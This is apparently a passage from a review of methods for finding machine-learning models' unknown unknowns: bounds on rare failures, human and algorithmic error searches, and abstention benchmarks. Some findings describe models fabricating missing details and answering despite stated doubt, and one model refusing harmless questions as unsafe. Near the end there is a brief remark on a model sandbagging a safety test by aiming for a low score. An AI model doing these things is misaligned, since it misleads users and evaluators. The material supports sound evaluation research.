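| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 570 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 140 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 |

The red-team paper also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts. It would pass StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts, with no harmful outputs 73.1% of the time. Cutting this chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and cutting it below 1% takes more than 4,603. The largest of the eight suites reviewed had 2,100. For a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to get below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. A clean result on these suites is therefore decent evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. To bound a rate at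 one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

### How deployment breaks the assumptions

Good–Turing and the rule of three assume that the cases come from the same conditions as future use, that they are independent, and that somebody recognises a failure when it happens. All three assumptions are doubtful in a working hospital. *R-BED* states the first two next to its bound.

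A clean record from last year gives no upper bound on the failure rate once the hospital buys a new scanner, admits different patients or faces an epidemic. One of the models that Chapagai and colleagues tested missed almost all oedema cases at a second hospital, and no number of extra test images from the first hospital would have revealed this. A model retrained by its developers may also give a different answer to any image, so results from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

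Dependent cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 clean results come from 300 patients with ten images each, and the tool gets either all or none of a patient's images right. The hospital then has only 300 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 1%, ten times higher than it would be for 3,000 independent results.

The same problem affects safeguards. If the tool misses 5% of pneumonias and the radiologist misses 4%, multiplying the rates gives 0.2% missed by both, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent. *R-BED* recommends using bounds that hold whatever the dependence, which here run from 0% to 4%. The true figure would be near 4% if the tool also missed the pneumonias that the radiologist misses. The same caution applies to combining several models to protect against unknown unknowns.

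The most serious limitation of these methods is that they count a failure, even of a type nobody foresaw, only if someone recognises that the answer was wrong. If reviewers notice only half of the tool's mistakes, 3,000 cases with no noticed mistakes give an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. If they notice one in ten, the bound is 1%. When the tool reports pneumonia because of a scanner mark and the doctor prescribes antibiotics, the patient may go home well and the record will show a success. The hospital could reduce the problem by choosing cases at random and paying for a second, independent diagnosis of each. Even then, a diagnosis of pneumonia would count as correct if the patient had a disease that no doctor can yet distinguish from it.

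## Experiments in which people search for confident errors

Good–Turing estimates depend on failures appearing on their own in a sample of cases. Rare failures may take a very long time to appear, so some researchers have paid people to look for them. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described one such experiment, a search for confident errors, in *Beat the Machine* (2011; journal version 2015).

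### Beat the Machine

One of their two models scored web pages for hate speech so that advertisers could avoid appearing beside it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. Suppose such a model correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 are hateful, and the model misses one of them. To find that page, a checker has to read all 20,000, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the model wrongly flagged. Without such a check, the company may never learn of the model's mistake, whereas in credit-card fraud the customer eventually complains.

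The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and asked them to submit the addresses of pages that the model would get wrong. They revised the payment rule several times. At first a worker earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that the model misclassified, but had to wait minutes or hours for human judges to confirm the error. The researchers then showed workers the model's answer immediately. Many workers then submitted harmless pages that the model had flagged as hate speech, which are much easier to find than hate speech it missed. Others submitted random pages and always claimed that the model was wrong.

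In the final version, the researchers set a separate task for each direction of error. The bonus for finding a mistake was proportional to the model's confidence, reaching the full 50 cents when the model was nearly 100% confident.

For comparison, student interns checked pages in the usual way. The researchers divided the model's confidence scores into equal bands and drew the same number of random pages from each. They repeated the experiment with a model that detects adult content.

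| Model | Errors among the pages students checked | Errors among the pages workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The errors the workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the model had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, while most of the errors the students found were near misses. To check whether the workers had just collected oddities, the researchers trained a new model on some of the workers' finds and tested it on the rest. It did well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. It did badly on the students' finds, so the two methods were finding different kinds of errors.

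The percentages exaggerate the workers' advantage. Workers saw the model's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could drop any page the model got right. The 27% therefore excludes pages that workers tried and abandoned, while the 9% includes every page the students read. Cost per error would be a fairer comparison. Neither percentage estimates how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the pages were not a random sample of ordinary traffic.

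The experiment is especially valuable because nobody planted the errors. Workers could search the whole web, and Attenberg and colleagues mention that it contains hate speech against dwarves and against data miners. Few developers would think to include such examples in a test.

### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

Hunting for pages takes imagination and time. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people a simpler job, which was to supply the true label for cases that an algorithm selected. The algorithm works in four steps:

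1. It collects the cases that the model assigned to one chosen class with more than 65% confidence.
2. It sorts them into groups with short descriptions, such as "contains this word but not that one". It favours groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence, and which differ from the other groups.
3. It asks a person to label one random case from each group.
4. From then on, it picks the group with the highest score and asks for the label of another random case from that group. The score is the group's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups it has rarely checked.

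The last two steps form a multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after a gambler who must divide his coins between trying new slot machines with unknown odds and playing the best one so far. Each confident error earns a reward of 1, minus up to 0.2 for the labeller's time. Each group has a limited number of cases, so early results become less informative as the unchecked cases run out. The algorithm therefore weights each result by the fraction of the cases unchecked at the time that are still unchecked. If a group had 80 unchecked cases at the time of an early result and has 40 now, that result counts half.

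The researchers tested the method on four data sets and created the gaps in the training data themselves. They removed some subgroups from the training data in two collections of sentences about films. They removed every black cat and every dog that was not black from a collection of cat and dog photographs. For the fourth data set, they trained models on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested them on reviews of books.

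The grouping step concentrated the errors, making the entropy of their spread across groups 32–37% lower than when the researchers randomly shuffled the same cases between groups. Given labels for a fifth of the cases, the bandit step came closest to an ideal searcher's reward on three of the four data sets, and an existing bandit algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the photographs, the complete method also beat checking cases at random, checking the least confident ones, and checking those least like the training data. It returned often to a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and checked a group of white cats less, since the training data included white cats.

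Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that all this depends on the features. If no recorded feature distinguishes the errors from other cases, no algorithm can do better than blind search. For the X-ray tool, bedside patients would form a group only if the features captured the scanner mark or something correlated with it.

### Which errors are worth finding?

The bandit algorithm earns the same reward for its fiftieth white chihuahua as for its first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this encourages it to keep finding similar errors. In their version of the photograph experiment, which removed black cats from the training data, the first five errors from an ideal bandit search were mostly striped tabbies near a cage. A developer would learn little more from fifty such photographs than from five, and the search might never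 find a different weakness.

They propose rewarding a set of errors for how much of the test data it "covers":

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q)

The sum runs over every case x in the test data, c(x) is the model's confidence in that case, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and a discovered error q, from 0 to 1. Because the formula takes the maximum similarity, only the discovered error most similar to x counts for that case.

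Suppose the X-ray tool wrongly reports pneumonia, with 90% confidence, for two bedside patients and two children. The two images in each pair have a similarity of 0.8, and images from different pairs have a similarity of 0. Finding the first bedside error gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62. Finding the second bedside error then adds only 0.18, while finding an error in one of the children adds another 1.62. The bandit algorithm's reward would be the same for either of these next finds.

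Bansal and Weld's search estimates how likely each case is to be an error and always checks the one with the highest expected gain. By the coverage measure, it beat the bandit algorithm by 24–46% on the four data sets. It reached 48–74% of the score of a similar search that was given the locations of all the errors. They acknowledge that the comparison with the bandit algorithm is somewhat unfair because that algorithm had a different goal.

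Maurer and Bennette (2018) raise a more basic objection to both methods in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. Even a well-calibrated model, they argue, makes a predictable number of confident errors. The objection is especially strong here because the experiments counted any prediction with more than 65% confidence as confident. A calibrated model is wrong on 35% of cases at 65% confidence, so an error at that level is hardly an unknown unknown.

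They divide the number of errors found by the number that the model's own confidence predicts:

discovery ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − c)

where the sum runs over the checked cases. If a radiologist checks 100 of the X-ray tool's answers, each given at 95% confidence, she should expect five errors. Finding five gives a ratio of 1, and finding 20 gives a ratio of 4, which is evidence that the tool is overconfident on that kind of patient. This seems the best of the three measures for deciding whether a search has found anything. It is simple to calculate, and it does not need a threshold for "high confidence".

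Maurer and Bennette also found a flaw in the coverage measure. It uses the confidence of the cases around an error, not of the error itself, so a search can score well by finding many low-confidence errors. In 1,000 trials on each of the four data sets, checking the least confident cases above the threshold typically scored higher on coverage than the search designed to maximise it, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported.

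Maurer and Bennette propose a search that gives larger rewards for more confident errors and subtracts a penalty when the errors found so far are far from the rest of the test data. On the two collections of film sentences, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, all the methods had similar discovery ratios. On the photographs, where overconfidence was common at higher confidence, their search's median ratio was 1.2 times the coverage search's and 1.6 times the bandit algorithm's.

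### Contradicting the model's rules

Algorithms that select examples from a fixed test set can find only the errors that set contains. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) combined such algorithms with people who could write new examples. They first used the model's outputs to derive simple rules that approximate its confident answers. A rule for film reviews might predict "positive" for any review that contains "best" but not "bad". A worker on Mechanical Turk then saw a rule and a review that fitted it. If the model had misclassified the review, the worker reported the error. If not, the worker had to rewrite the review so that its true label changed but the rule still applied, for example to "The best part was leaving the cinema".

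The researchers tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages that might be spam, after removing a cluster of examples from each training set. They scored it by the errors found minus the cost of the workers' actions, and it beat the bandit algorithm by 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% respectively. Part of this advantage comes from letting workers create new errors, which the bandit algorithm cannot do.

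Choosing the next rule with a bandit algorithm instead of at random made no large difference. Showing workers the rules helped greatly with food reviews and text messages but not with film reviews. The rules for film reviews described the model poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%, so they sent workers looking in the wrong place.

### The cost of human search in images

Most people find it harder to produce a new image, such as an X-ray, than to rewrite a sentence. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini proposed looking for images that a model represents differently from how people describe them. They trained a model on 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on those three classes plus aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. For each confidently classified test image, they listed the most similar images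 twice, once according to the model's internal features and once according to people's written descriptions. They added the 100 images whose two lists overlapped least to the training data, with labels taken from the descriptions, then repeated the cycle with a new test set.

Accuracy rose from 46% in the first round to 82% in the tenth. When the researchers specified which three classes were missing, accuracy reached 83% by the fifth round. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 images of each missing class, and images beyond the first 200 added little. After the first few rounds, the model also became less confident in its remaining mistakes on those classes. Some unknown unknowns had therefore become known unknowns, which a hospital could pass to a person.

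The evidence that the method finds errors efficiently is weaker. In the first round, 55 of the 100 selected images belonged to the missing classes, but about 51% of all test images did, so random selection would have found nearly as many. The two older search methods found even fewer.

In practice, the method would also take far more human work than 100 labels a round. It needs descriptions of the whole test set, about 1,000 images, and the study used five per image. Han and colleagues took these from an existing collection of captions, so they didn't have to pay anyone to write them. A developer starting from scratch would need up to 5,000 captions for each round. Once five people have described an image as "a giraffe by a tree", the developer can also compare the word "giraffe" with the model's answer directly, without any search.

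### Google's public challenge

In early 2021, Google invited researchers and developers to enter CATS4ML, a contest announced in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021). Participants looked for errors in the Open Images Dataset, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and submitted pairs of an image and a label. They scored when human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models. The organisers wanted ordinary photographs because researchers already knew how to fool models by manipulating pixels.

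*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The collection holds about nine million images, and the contest covered 23 labels, such as "bird", "nurse" and "funeral". Only ten people submitted entries, but they produced 10,668 different valid pairs. The organisers then had 19 raters in the United States, India and Canada judge every pair, and 14 more judge the pairs on which people or models disagreed.

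For 38.5% of the contest's pairs, fewer than two-thirds of the raters agreed on an answer. They disagreed partly about what the question meant, such as whether a painting of a bird counts as a bird. *Beat the Machine* had assumed that nobody would dispute the truth once they saw it, and this assumption fails for these pairs. Radiologists also disagree about X-rays, so a hospital that offered a bounty for errors would need a rule for deciding who was right.

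At least one of six Google models was wrong on 72.8% of the 6,564 pairs with a clear answer, and all six were wrong on 10.8%. These are about 45% and 7% of all submitted pairs. The most common cause of error was visual similarity, for instance between a bat and a bird. The figures count wrong answers at any level of confidence, so they do not show how many errors were confident.

### Planted errors and fixed pools

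The experiments differ in where people looked for errors and in who put the errors there.

| Study | Where the search took place | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Attenberg and colleagues | The open web | Real weaknesses of the models |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Fixed test sets | Examples removed from training; in one case, a switch from electronics to books |
| Bansal and Weld; Maurer and Bennette | Fixed test sets | The same kinds of gap |
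| Vandenhof and Law | Fixed test sets, plus texts that workers wrote | A cluster removed from training |
| Han and colleagues | Photographs of six kinds of object | Three kinds removed from training |
| Parrish and colleagues | One image collection and 23 labels | Real weaknesses of the models |

To measure what share of the errors a method finds, or to compare it with a perfect searcher, researchers need data in which they already know every true label. Planting a gap also guarantees that there is something to find. But the researchers then know about the errors in advance. They knew that black cats were missing because they had removed them, and they chose a test set full of black cats. Success shows that a method can find a kind of gap that someone has already thought of, in data that contains examples of it.

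The caged tabbies are a partial exception. Bansal and Weld had removed black cats, not striped tabbies, so the search seems to have found a weakness they had not planted. They used the photographs to illustrate repetition and did not investigate how the cages were related to the errors.

As with the statistical estimates, an error counts in these searches only if a person recognises it. The searches are therefore better suited to finding errors involving the scanner mark than errors involving a disease that no doctor has yet described.

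### Do groups of errors lead people to the right conclusion?

A set of errors is useful to a developer only if she can work out what they have in common. To help with this, researchers have built slice discovery algorithms, which group cases that have similar content and a high error rate. A person then looks at a group and describes the weakness in words, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow". A wrong description can be expensive, because the company may send cars to photograph snowy roads when the model already works well in snow.

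Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people form correct hypotheses about where a model underperforms. They trained an ordinary image model to detect objects in photographs and studied the errors it made naturally. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and wrote a hypothesis about each group. Some groups came from the algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors. The researchers then searched for images that fitted each hypothesis, whether or not the model had got them wrong. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

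| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The study was small, and the students were not experts in any field where such a model might be used. It still gives better evidence than most earlier evaluations, which tested only whether people could describe a group, not whether the description was true.

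Students found the two algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with about 9 for random errors. But hypotheses whose descriptions fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. When the description fitted at least 15 images, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall.

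Johnson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The algorithms select for errors, so a group may contain the few snowy photographs that the model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. The person sees a clear pattern but cannot know about the missing images. In Smithson's terms, the tool can replace unawareness with a false conviction. The remedy is to test each hypothesis on new cases before acting on it, and preferably to look for cases that contradict it.

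People also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Three students saw each group, and all three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. They agreed, for example, that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three hypotheses were different. A development team could use these differences by having several people look at each group separately and then testing all their hypotheses.

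### Language models as searchers

By 2025, researchers were using language models for much of this work, including describing the weaknesses. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model first receives a description of the task, such as detecting bicycles, and lists hypotheses about conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". It adds more hypotheses based on descriptions of the actual images. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. The method keeps a hypothesis only if the detector's error rate rises with this score.

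This method includes a fairly lenient version of the check that Johnson and colleagues recommended. It sorts the objects by fit, calculates the trend within many small ranges and keeps the steepest. With enough ranges, some will show a steep rise by chance. The researchers also tried a stricter version that requires a statistically significant correlation.

To test the method, three experienced researchers studied the errors of five vision models and defined 42 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these kinds. On the object-detection part of this benchmark, an average of 73% of the method's ten top-ranked results were correct, compared with 63% for the best existing method. The score measures how well a method recovers the experts' list. Before testing, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the listed groups with the correct answer, so that unlisted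 errors would not complicate the scoring. This benchmark used the models' real weaknesses, but the replacement removed any that the experts had missed, so a method could not earn credit for finding them.

Other recent methods create new tests instead of sorting old ones. *FailureAtlas* (2025) does this for models that generate pictures from text. It argues that earlier grouping methods could find only what a fixed data set happened to cover, whereas a program can write any prompt. The number of possible prompts makes the search difficult, because each picture takes time and money to generate. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to produce questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. They argue that people who search by hand tend to notice the most prominent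 objects in a picture and overlook small details. The generated questions become more detailed as training goes on.

Some of these systems still involve people. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a human labeller to check whether a case belongs to a suspected group of errors, and active learning to choose which cases to ask about. Its experiments are on detecting toxic language, a problem close to the one *Beat the Machine* began with.

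*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) gives the clearest report of a search going beyond its designers' list. It describes a small vision-language model meant to run on a phone or similar device. A stronger model tests the small one with questions and keeps a catalogue of its weaknesses, with a severity score for each and the questions that expose it. The developers started the catalogue with weaknesses they already knew or expected. Over successive rounds, the stronger model rewrote all of these entries and added failures in categories the developers had not included, such as refusals and gibberish arithmetic.

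These were unknown unknowns for the developers, at least in the sense that the developers had not listed them and no one had planted them. The method needs a stronger model to generate the questions, and the developers of the most capable models do not have one. The two models can also make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data, as members of an ensemble can.

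## Tests of whether models know what they do not know

People and stronger models can search for a model's errors, but they find them one at a time. They would need fewer searches if the model declined questions it was going to get wrong, so researchers also test whether language models know what they do not know. In these tests, researchers usually consider a model "aware" of a gap in its knowledge if it abstains, not if its confidence drops.

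### From four cells to a scoring table

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) takes its title from a 2023 paper by Zhangyue Yin and colleagues. Yin's dataset, SelfAware, pairs answerable questions with questions that nobody can answer because they are subjective, speculative or scientifically unsettled. A program checked whether the replies of twenty models expressed uncertainty. A particular model can also lack the answer to a question whose answer is well known, so in 2024 Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues compiled "I don't know" datasets for individual models and trained the models on them.

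In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted Cheng's version of the four cells to models that answer factual questions about photographs. They asked the model each question ten times, using a setting that makes its answers vary, and called the question known if at least seven answers were right. Then they asked the question again and classified the reply.

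| | The model has the answer | The model lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **It answers** | Known known (right answer) | Unknown unknown (wrong answer) |
| **It abstains** | Unknown known (needless refusal) | Known unknown (honest refusal) |

Here, an unknown known is an answer that the model has but withholds. This is closer to the phrase's literal meaning than the usual machine learning sense is. An unknown unknown is a wrong answer to a question whose answer the model lacks, however confident the model is. The main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of all questions that get either a right answer or a refusal when the model lacks the answer.

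Suppose a hospital tests three language models on 100 questions about medicines, and each model can answer 60 of them correctly. One model always answers and one always refuses. The third answers 51 of the 60 correctly and refuses the other nine. It also refuses 30 of the 40 questions it cannot answer correctly.

| Model | Right answers | Needless refusals | Honest refusals | Wrong answers | Unknown questions refused | Truthful rate |
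|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 60% |
| Always refuses | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Selective | 51 | 9 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 81% |

The model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the unknown questions but is useless to the hospital. The truthful rate ranks it last only because of the mix of questions. If each model had the answers to 20 of the 100 questions, the model that refuses everything would score 80%, and the selective model, with its refusal rates unchanged, would score 77%.

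Song and colleagues used the same 60–40 mix. Before any extra training, their smaller model, a version of LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, had a truthful rate of 47.6%, not far above the 40% it would have scored by refusing every question. Right answers contributed 45.8 percentage points of this and honest refusals only 1.8. Training the model to imitate correct answers and refusals raised the truthful rate to 67.1% but lowered right answers to 34.4%. A method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies reached a truthful rate of only 60.0% but kept right answers at 45.9%, so a hospital might reasonably prefer the second model despite its lower score.

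They also tested the models on medical images, where they counted only refusals as correct because they assumed the models lacked the expertise to answer. The best version scored 93.9%, but a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored 100%.

### Results on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions, including some with false premises, outdated answers or missing details. For example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight, so a good reply would ask for it.

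The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, the generation of GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions they abstained on ranged from nearly all in one dataset to almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when the models fail to abstain.

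*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on needless refusals. Its 1,200 questions include 960 from public collections and 240 with no available answer. Some of the 240 ask about invented things, such as who painted the mural "Northern Survey" for the Alderport civic hall. Others combine plausible elements into a relation that no source supports, or leave out something essential. The researchers tested nine open-weight models, the newest of which was Qwen3.5, on 867 answerable and 213 unanswerable questions, with the reasoning modes of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models turned off. The last row of the table is a calculated baseline.

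| Model | Right, of answerable | Abstained, of answerable | Abstained, of unanswerable | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3% | 5.7% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44.2% | 3.6% | 93.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 36.0% | 100% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 35.5% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 100% | 19.7% |

Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on more than a third of the answerable ones. Three of the smaller models scored below the baseline. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 67% of questions as if they were unsafe. Meng and colleagues rightly gave no credit for these refusals, because treating a harmless question as unsafe is not the same as recognising a gap in knowledge.

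Some of Qwen3-8B's refusals are wrongly labelled "needless". The questions have answers, but the model may not have had them, in which case abstaining was honest. Song and colleagues' repeated sampling would help to identify such refusals, but Meng and colleagues asked each question only once per prompt.

Şenol and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude 5 Sonnet, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4. They ran fourteen models in August 2026, with reasoning turned off, on 3,000 questions in four equal groups: invented people and things, events after the model's training, obscure facts, and documents with the relevant value blacked out. Their overall score is

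0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of falsehood + 0.25 × calibration

where restraint is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, avoidance of falsehood is the share that are not unqualified wrong answers, and calibration covers only the unqualified answers. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, and Claude models took the top four places.

A serious problem with this measure is that it rewards blanket refusal. A model that refused all but a handful of questions would get almost full marks on the first two parts and score about 0.75 or more overall, while ten of the fourteen models tested scored below 0.6. The researchers ruled out blanket refusal only for the blacked-out documents. When they restored the missing value in 259 of them, the models answered correctly 99.2% of the time. They made no such comparison for the other three groups.

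The scores also depend on a program that sorted the replies by fixed rules. Two people who independently labelled 560 replies agreed closely with each other but much less with the program, which understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average. It understated restraint less for Claude models than for the others, so Claude's lead is probably smaller than it looks. The four Claude models still ranked highest on this sample when the human labels were used.

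A good score on one part of the test is a poor guide to scores on the others. Claude 4.5 Haiku showed restraint on 86% of questions but scored only 0.58 on calibration, while GPT-5.4-mini showed restraint on 28% and had the second-best calibration score, 0.63. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on the part about invented things and first on the part about blacked-out documents. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records should therefore test it on records with missing values, because refusing to discuss invented diseases is weak evidence that a model will notice a missing blood test.

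### Do invented questions stand in for real gaps?

Researchers use invented questions because they can be confident that no right answer exists. But these questions may be recognisable in ways that questions about real gaps in a model's knowledge are not. Meng and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier on the words and letter patterns in their 120 development questions. On the test questions, the classifier separated unanswerable from answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.98, although it contained no facts about the world. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" suggested an invented question. A language model could use similar cues, so Qwen3-8B's perfect record does not show that it can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

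Abstention rates also depend on the type of invented question. Llama-3-8B abstained on 40% of the questions that openly left something out, 4% of those about invented names and none of those that combined plausible elements. The average rate therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each type the designers wrote.

Şenol and colleagues' results offer some support for using questions about invented things. Across the fourteen models, scores on these questions correlated at 0.91 with scores on obscure but real facts, so a test with invented names ranked the models much as a test of real gaps in knowledge would. The correlation may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, because neither group had matching easy questions. Models scored worst on the obscure facts, which are probably the closest of the four groups to the gaps users run into.

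### What counts as known?

Song and colleagues chose to class a question as known if the model answers it correctly in at least seven of ten tries. A question with six right answers therefore counts as unknown, and the test gives credit for refusing it, although the model would usually have answered correctly. The result also depends on how the researchers ask. Under the ten-sample rule, LLaVA-1.5 knew the answers to 60% of the test questions, but it got only 45.8% of the full set right when asked once more and allowed to give its most likely answer. It therefore failed on at least 14 of every 60 questions classed as known.

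Small changes in a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. Meng and colleagues' standard prompt describes the model as a careful question-answering system that should abstain only when the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. With a shorter prompt, which begins "Answer the question or explicitly abstain", Llama-3-8B abstained on 73% of the unanswerable questions instead of 11%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 41% to 37%. Because the same model produced both results, the 11% reflected its response to the instructions as much as any ability to recognise what it did not know.

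*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses the entropy of a model's probabilities over possible words, rather than the model's own self-assessment, to judge whether a question is within its knowledge. Low entropy is taken as a sign that it is. A second model learns to write questions that produce large changes in entropy, which are assumed to lie near the boundary of the first model's knowledge. On three existing sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, entropy separated the two groups better than seven other methods, with an average accuracy over the two groups of 67–70%. The experiments used small, older models, such as ChatGLM3-6B and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

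Like the entropy formula for ensembles, this definition does not use the true answer, so a confident wrong answer counts as knowledge. Song and colleagues instead sample answers and check them against the truth, which is slower but avoids this problem.

### Is the question at fault, or the model?

As with agents, the right response to "I don't know" depends on whether the question is incomplete or the model lacks a fact. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell these cases apart, a practical distinction similar to the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A model had to answer the question, label it "data uncertain" if it was ambiguous or incomplete, or label it "model uncertain" if an answer existed but was beyond the model.

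The researchers gave more than 3,500 questions to 18 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models could not use search or other tools. If a model failed to answer an answerable question, the correct label was "model uncertain". For each label, the researchers calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the model applies the label to most of the cases where it is correct and few where it is not.

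Most models were better at recognising faulty questions than at recognising their own limits. On questions that required factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for "data uncertain" and 29.0 for "model uncertain", while Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0 with its reasoning mode off. GPT-4o did better, with 78.2 and 66.6, although it answered far fewer of these questions correctly than Gemini.

Models made labelling errors in both directions. In one problem, Marissa makes three-quarters as much chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, and the task is to find how much they make together in a day. Nobody can solve it without knowing how much Ruiz makes, but models often labelled it as beyond their ability. Another question was which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that lacked the answer often labelled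 the question as vague.

Reasoning sometimes made models worse at recognising their own limits. On mathematical problems, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 on this measure, while the reasoning version scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on problems with solutions makes models treat every problem as solvable, so that a failure looks like a fault in the question. But reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on factual questions from 4.0 to 35.6, and the highest score on the mathematical problems, 89.5, came from GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model.

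### Predicting success before trying

In abstention tests, a model usually decides whether to give a short answer. On a long task, such as repairing a program, a model that could predict failure at the start would save its user time and money. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success, then compared the estimates with the results. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

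In the first experiment, models estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

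The second experiment attached a cost to failure. A model received nine offers of work in a row, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, so with a probability of success p the expected profit from accepting was

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and accepting made sense only when p was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average.

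GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after failures, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half. Its profit rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. Both models' choices were roughly sensible given the probabilities they had stated, but those probabilities were too high, which caused the losses.

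In the third experiment, the models attempted 499 real software repairs that take many steps and gave a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about the task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The four configurations with reasoning turned on were no better than the others.

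Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence also limits some kinds of misbehaviour. A model that tried to hide its ability by aiming for a particular low score on a safety test would have to predict which questions it could answer correctly. An overconfident model would miss some of the questions it had planned to get right, so its score would be lower than intended, possibly low enough for evaluators to notice.

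### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give two explanations for confident falsehoods, one for each stage of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

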